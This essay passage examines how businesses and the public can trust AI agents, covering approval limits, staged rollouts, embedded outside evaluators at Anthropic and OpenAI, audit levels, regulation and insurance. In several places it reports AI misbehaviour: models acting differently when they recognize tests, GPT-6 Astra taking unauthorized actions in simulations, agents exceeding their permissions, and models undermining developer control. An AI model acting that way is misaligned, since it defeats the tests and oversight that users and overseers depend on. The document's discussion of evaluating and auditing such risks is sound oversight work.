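Companies commonly limit what their agents may do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. It found, according to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), that 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person must intervene, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. Anthropic found that up to 80% of actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. These figures show that companies think limits are worthwhile, but they don't measure losses with and without them.

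The shop can raise its limits as it gathers evidence. Suppose a human approval takes two minutes, costs $1 and always catches a wrong refund. If staff check 300 randomly chosen refunds and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. The expected loss on an unapproved $100 refund is then at most $1, no more than the approval costs, so the agent can send refunds up to $100 by itself. After 1,500 checked refunds without a mistake, the error rate is probably below 0.2%, and the limit can rise to $500.

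At the shop's volume, 1,500 refunds could arrive within days, which is too short a period to include the Christmas returns or a new kind of fraud. Spreading the sample over several months would be safer. Customers may also learn the limit and ask for $99 five times, so the agent needs a limit per customer too.

Late checks are more useful when actions can be reversed. If the payment system holds each refund for 24 hours, the shop can cancel any wrong refund that its three-stage check finds in that time. Without the delay, the shop would have to ask the customer to return the money. The delay also makes honest customers wait a day longer for their refunds.

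Most agent mistakes seem to be recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. A model rated 79% of them as causing no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. People don't report every incident, and serious ones are probably more likely to be posted publicly. Both this collection and Anthropic's 0.8% suggest that the shop can concentrate human approval on a small share of actions, though neither shows how much money an undo function saves.

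### Staged release and new models

In September the supplier offers a new model. As with new driving software, the shop can limit the damage from mistakes by starting with 5% of customers, or about 960 of the week's 19,200 conversations. If the new model makes mistakes in 2% of them, about 19 customers are affected instead of 384. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would be too small to detect in 960 conversations, so a staged release mainly limits large failures. The field evidence comes from another industry, driverless taxis, where Waymo could stop its freeway rides without stopping its city service.

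A new model can be worse than the old one in some ways even when it is more capable overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on a test of command-line work. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which presents Transluce's research, explains that Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which stopped 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Time-outs need a different fix from bad reasoning, so reading the transcripts kept the developers from fixing the wrong problem. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

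The scanner also needs a new test. Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again whenever its own model changes, since another model may interpret the same question differently. A new refund agent can cause errors even in an unchanged scanner, for instance by apologizing in words that the scanner associates with failure. The shop should therefore run its saved incidents, have people label a fresh sample, and return the limit on unapproved refunds to $100 until the new model has its own record.

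## Outside auditors and the cost of trusting an AI company

The online shop can test a refund agent on its own customers' cases, but it can't find out how the supplier trained the model behind the agent, or what the model did when the supplier's staff used it before release. An insurer setting a premium and a government worried about cyberattacks have the same problem. They can take the supplier's word or rely on an outsider whom the supplier has allowed to inspect.

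### What outsiders can't see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Third, a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests whether models work against their developers, cites the 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

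Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. More testing doesn't solve it. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 tests without a failure show a failure rate below 0.1%, but only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

An AI company has all the access it needs to assess its own models, but it also has a stake in the result. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in a risk report from February, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate. Part of it came from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

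Careful wording in a public report can also hide a close call from customers. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

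### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help attackers or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it, and the evaluators then publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace.

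A Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes more of the terms. The team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to its members as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these assessments, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

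These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, but readers had to trust that the reviewers hadn't softened anything in advance.

A much larger report followed on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models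 for free.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check most of the reasoning behind its estimate, so anyone who accepts the estimate is trusting METR's judgement. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report. The categories it announced in October are narrower, so later reports may include more. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

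### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access on 12 September. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares those agreements with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams |
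| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model and records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
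| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, through its own software |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and it and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing.

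OpenAI can ask for redactions and for delays before publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

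Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. The restriction is serious if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise before release. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

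Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators wider access, but Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets.

### Levels of assurance

A customer who reads that outsiders have assessed a model can't tell whether two people spent a week on it or six people spent four months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show the difference. It defines an audit as outsiders using secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that develops standards for such audits.

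Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The paper treats it as the baseline and Level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Each higher level requires deeper access and relies less on what the company says. Level 4 is "treaty-grade", meaning rival countries could rely on it.

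Suppose a company claims that it monitors every internal use of its newest model. With Level 1 access, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitoring and try it on a few cases. In a more demanding audit, the auditor could choose which logs to open and which engineers to interview. But a dishonest company could leave some uses out of the logs. To rule that out, the auditor would need evidence the company can't edit, such as readings from sealed meters in its data centres that record how much computing it uses. Transluce's pilot looks closer to Level 1, and METR's work at Anthropic closer to Level 2.

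The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard has the more modest aim of giving evaluators a common way to document the conditions they worked under. Transluce will use it in its report. Documenting these conditions takes little effort and would at least stop readers from mistaking a narrow review for a broad one.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits at all. Accountants can verify a balance sheet because companies prepare it in a standard form, but AI companies don't make standardized safety claims, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe. It is a weaker objection to narrower findings, such as METR's discovery of the miscounted survey answer, because they can be made without new science.

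### Deadlines in Washington and powers in Brussels

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

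The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't define who may do the work or what independence means. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the point is sound.

An audit is itself close to a credence good, because the buyer of an AI service seldom learns whether the auditor checked carefully enough. If a careful audit costs $500,000 and a careless one costs $50,000, and both satisfy the Accord, a company under pressure to cut costs will choose the careless one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary published by Federal News Network, makes the same case for rules, which would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

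Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation, or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. These penalties give companies a reason to cooperate, but the Commission still has to find experts who know what to look for.

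### What an audit costs

Team sizes allow a rough estimate of the labour. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI will take about 4,000. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first would cost $220,000 and the second $800,000. These figures exclude computing and the time company staff spend answering questions and checking drafts for secrets. According to The Decoder, AVERI was aiming to raise $13 million for 14 staff, which is over $900,000 each, though the money may have to last more than a year.

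Ordinary AI products are much cheaper to assess. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that verifying an average high-risk system, such as software for sorting job applicants, would cost €3,000 to €7,500. The system would cost about €170,000, so verification would raise the total by roughly 2% to 4%.

For large AI companies, finding evaluators may be harder than paying for them. If each of the Accord's six signatories wanted a permanent team of six, they would need 36 evaluators, and METR is already working with two of the signatories. AI companies also want to hire good evaluators themselves. Desai adds that the work requires both technical experts who understand how models behave and assurance professionals who know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither group can automatically do the other's job.

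### Who pays the auditor

When an AI company pays for its own audit, which is a form of bonding, the auditor may go easy on it to win next year's contract. METR and Transluce avoid this problem by taking no fee, and AVERI accepts credits for using AI models but no cash from their developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). AVERI still relies on donors, who include employees of leading AI companies and an insurance firm with an interest in seeing more audits.

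An evaluator that refuses an AI company's money can still lack independence in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the conflict rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't turn away its government examiners.

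The last point seems the most important, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to keep it happy, even without a fee. METR's published criticism suggests that this dependence hasn't silenced it, but outsiders can't know what a less dependent evaluator would have written. The right to disclose redactions and refused requests helps by making interference visible. A stronger remedy would be for companies to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the auditors, so that a company couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

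### Findings that go out of date

In November, METR published a review of the risk from the models that Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July. If a company changes its main model every month, an annual audit of one model covers one version in twelve.

An auditor can assess the company instead of the model, as Brundage recommends. If the auditor establishes that the company tests every new version properly and holds back those that fail, the finding also applies to later versions, as long as the company follows the procedure. Waymo makes a similar argument for its driving software. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR examined the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. But a good procedure can fail when a new model learns to recognize the tests.

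The other response is to repeat the technical tests more often. The American accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance firm, now offer an assessment for AI agents that combines AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check how a company protects its customers' data. Testers return every quarter. If an agent were updated monthly, they would still test only one version in three, but a fault that the tests could detect would go unnoticed for about three months at most.

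### Small firms and shared audits

A $200,000 audit equals 2% of a start-up's revenue if it takes in $10 million, but 0.002% for a company that takes in $10 billion. Desai warns that the market will have gaps if smaller firms can't afford assurance, and recommends matching the requirements to the risk. Most small firms build on another company's model, so they could rely on the developer's audit of that model and pay only for a check of what they added, such as the refund agent's instructions and permissions.

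Customers can save even more by sharing an audit. Suppose 500 customers of one AI supplier each spend $5,000 on questionnaires and tests, or $2.5 million in total. If the supplier bought one $200,000 audit and each customer spent $200 reading the report, the total would be $300,000. Hospitals could also save by sharing a testing laboratory. Sharing works only if the customers accept the same standard, since a supplier with 20 customers who each demand a different audit saves nothing.

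A shared audit also doesn't cover questions specific to one customer. It might confirm that the supplier tests its updates, but the shop would still have to check that the agent correctly applies the shop's rules on partial returns. And if the auditor misses a problem, all 500 customers relying on the audit could miss it too.

### Insurance and guarantees

No audit removes all doubt, and insurance puts a price on the remaining risk. Suppose a serious failure of a refund agent would cost a shop $1 million. An insurer believes that half of such agents have a 0.5% chance of failing in a year and the other half a 3.5% chance, but it can't tell which are which. It therefore has to charge every shop for the average risk of 2%, which is an expected loss of $20,000. Adding 50% for expenses and profit brings the premium to $30,000.

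If insurers could use an audit to tell the two groups apart, they would charge shops with the safer agents $7,500 and the others $52,500. A shop with a safer agent would save $22,500 a year, so it shouldn't pay more than that for an annual audit. Five such shops using the same agent could together afford a $100,000 audit. This is why Brundage expects insurers as well as regulators to create demand for audits. A certificate such as AIUC-1 is useful to an insurer to the extent that certified agents fail less often, and it will take years of claims to establish whether they do.

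Insurers can handle many separate accidents more easily than one that affects everybody. If 1,000 insured shops each have an independent 2% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, the insurer can expect about 20 claims, or $20 million, and collects $30 million in premiums. If all the shops use the same model and a faulty update makes every agent fail at once, the claims come to $1 billion. Insurers therefore limit what they will pay for such losses, or exclude them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the company Verisk, that stop general liability policies from covering claims arising from generative AI. A shop whose policy has such a clause would need separate cover for its agent.

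A supplier can also offer a guarantee, such as a promise to pay for any wrongful refund. This gives the supplier a direct reason to prevent wrongful refunds, and a customer can take the promise as a sign of confidence. The limit on the guarantee shows how confident the supplier is. If the supplier will pay at most $50,000 for a failure that costs the shop $1 million, the shop still bears 95% of the loss.
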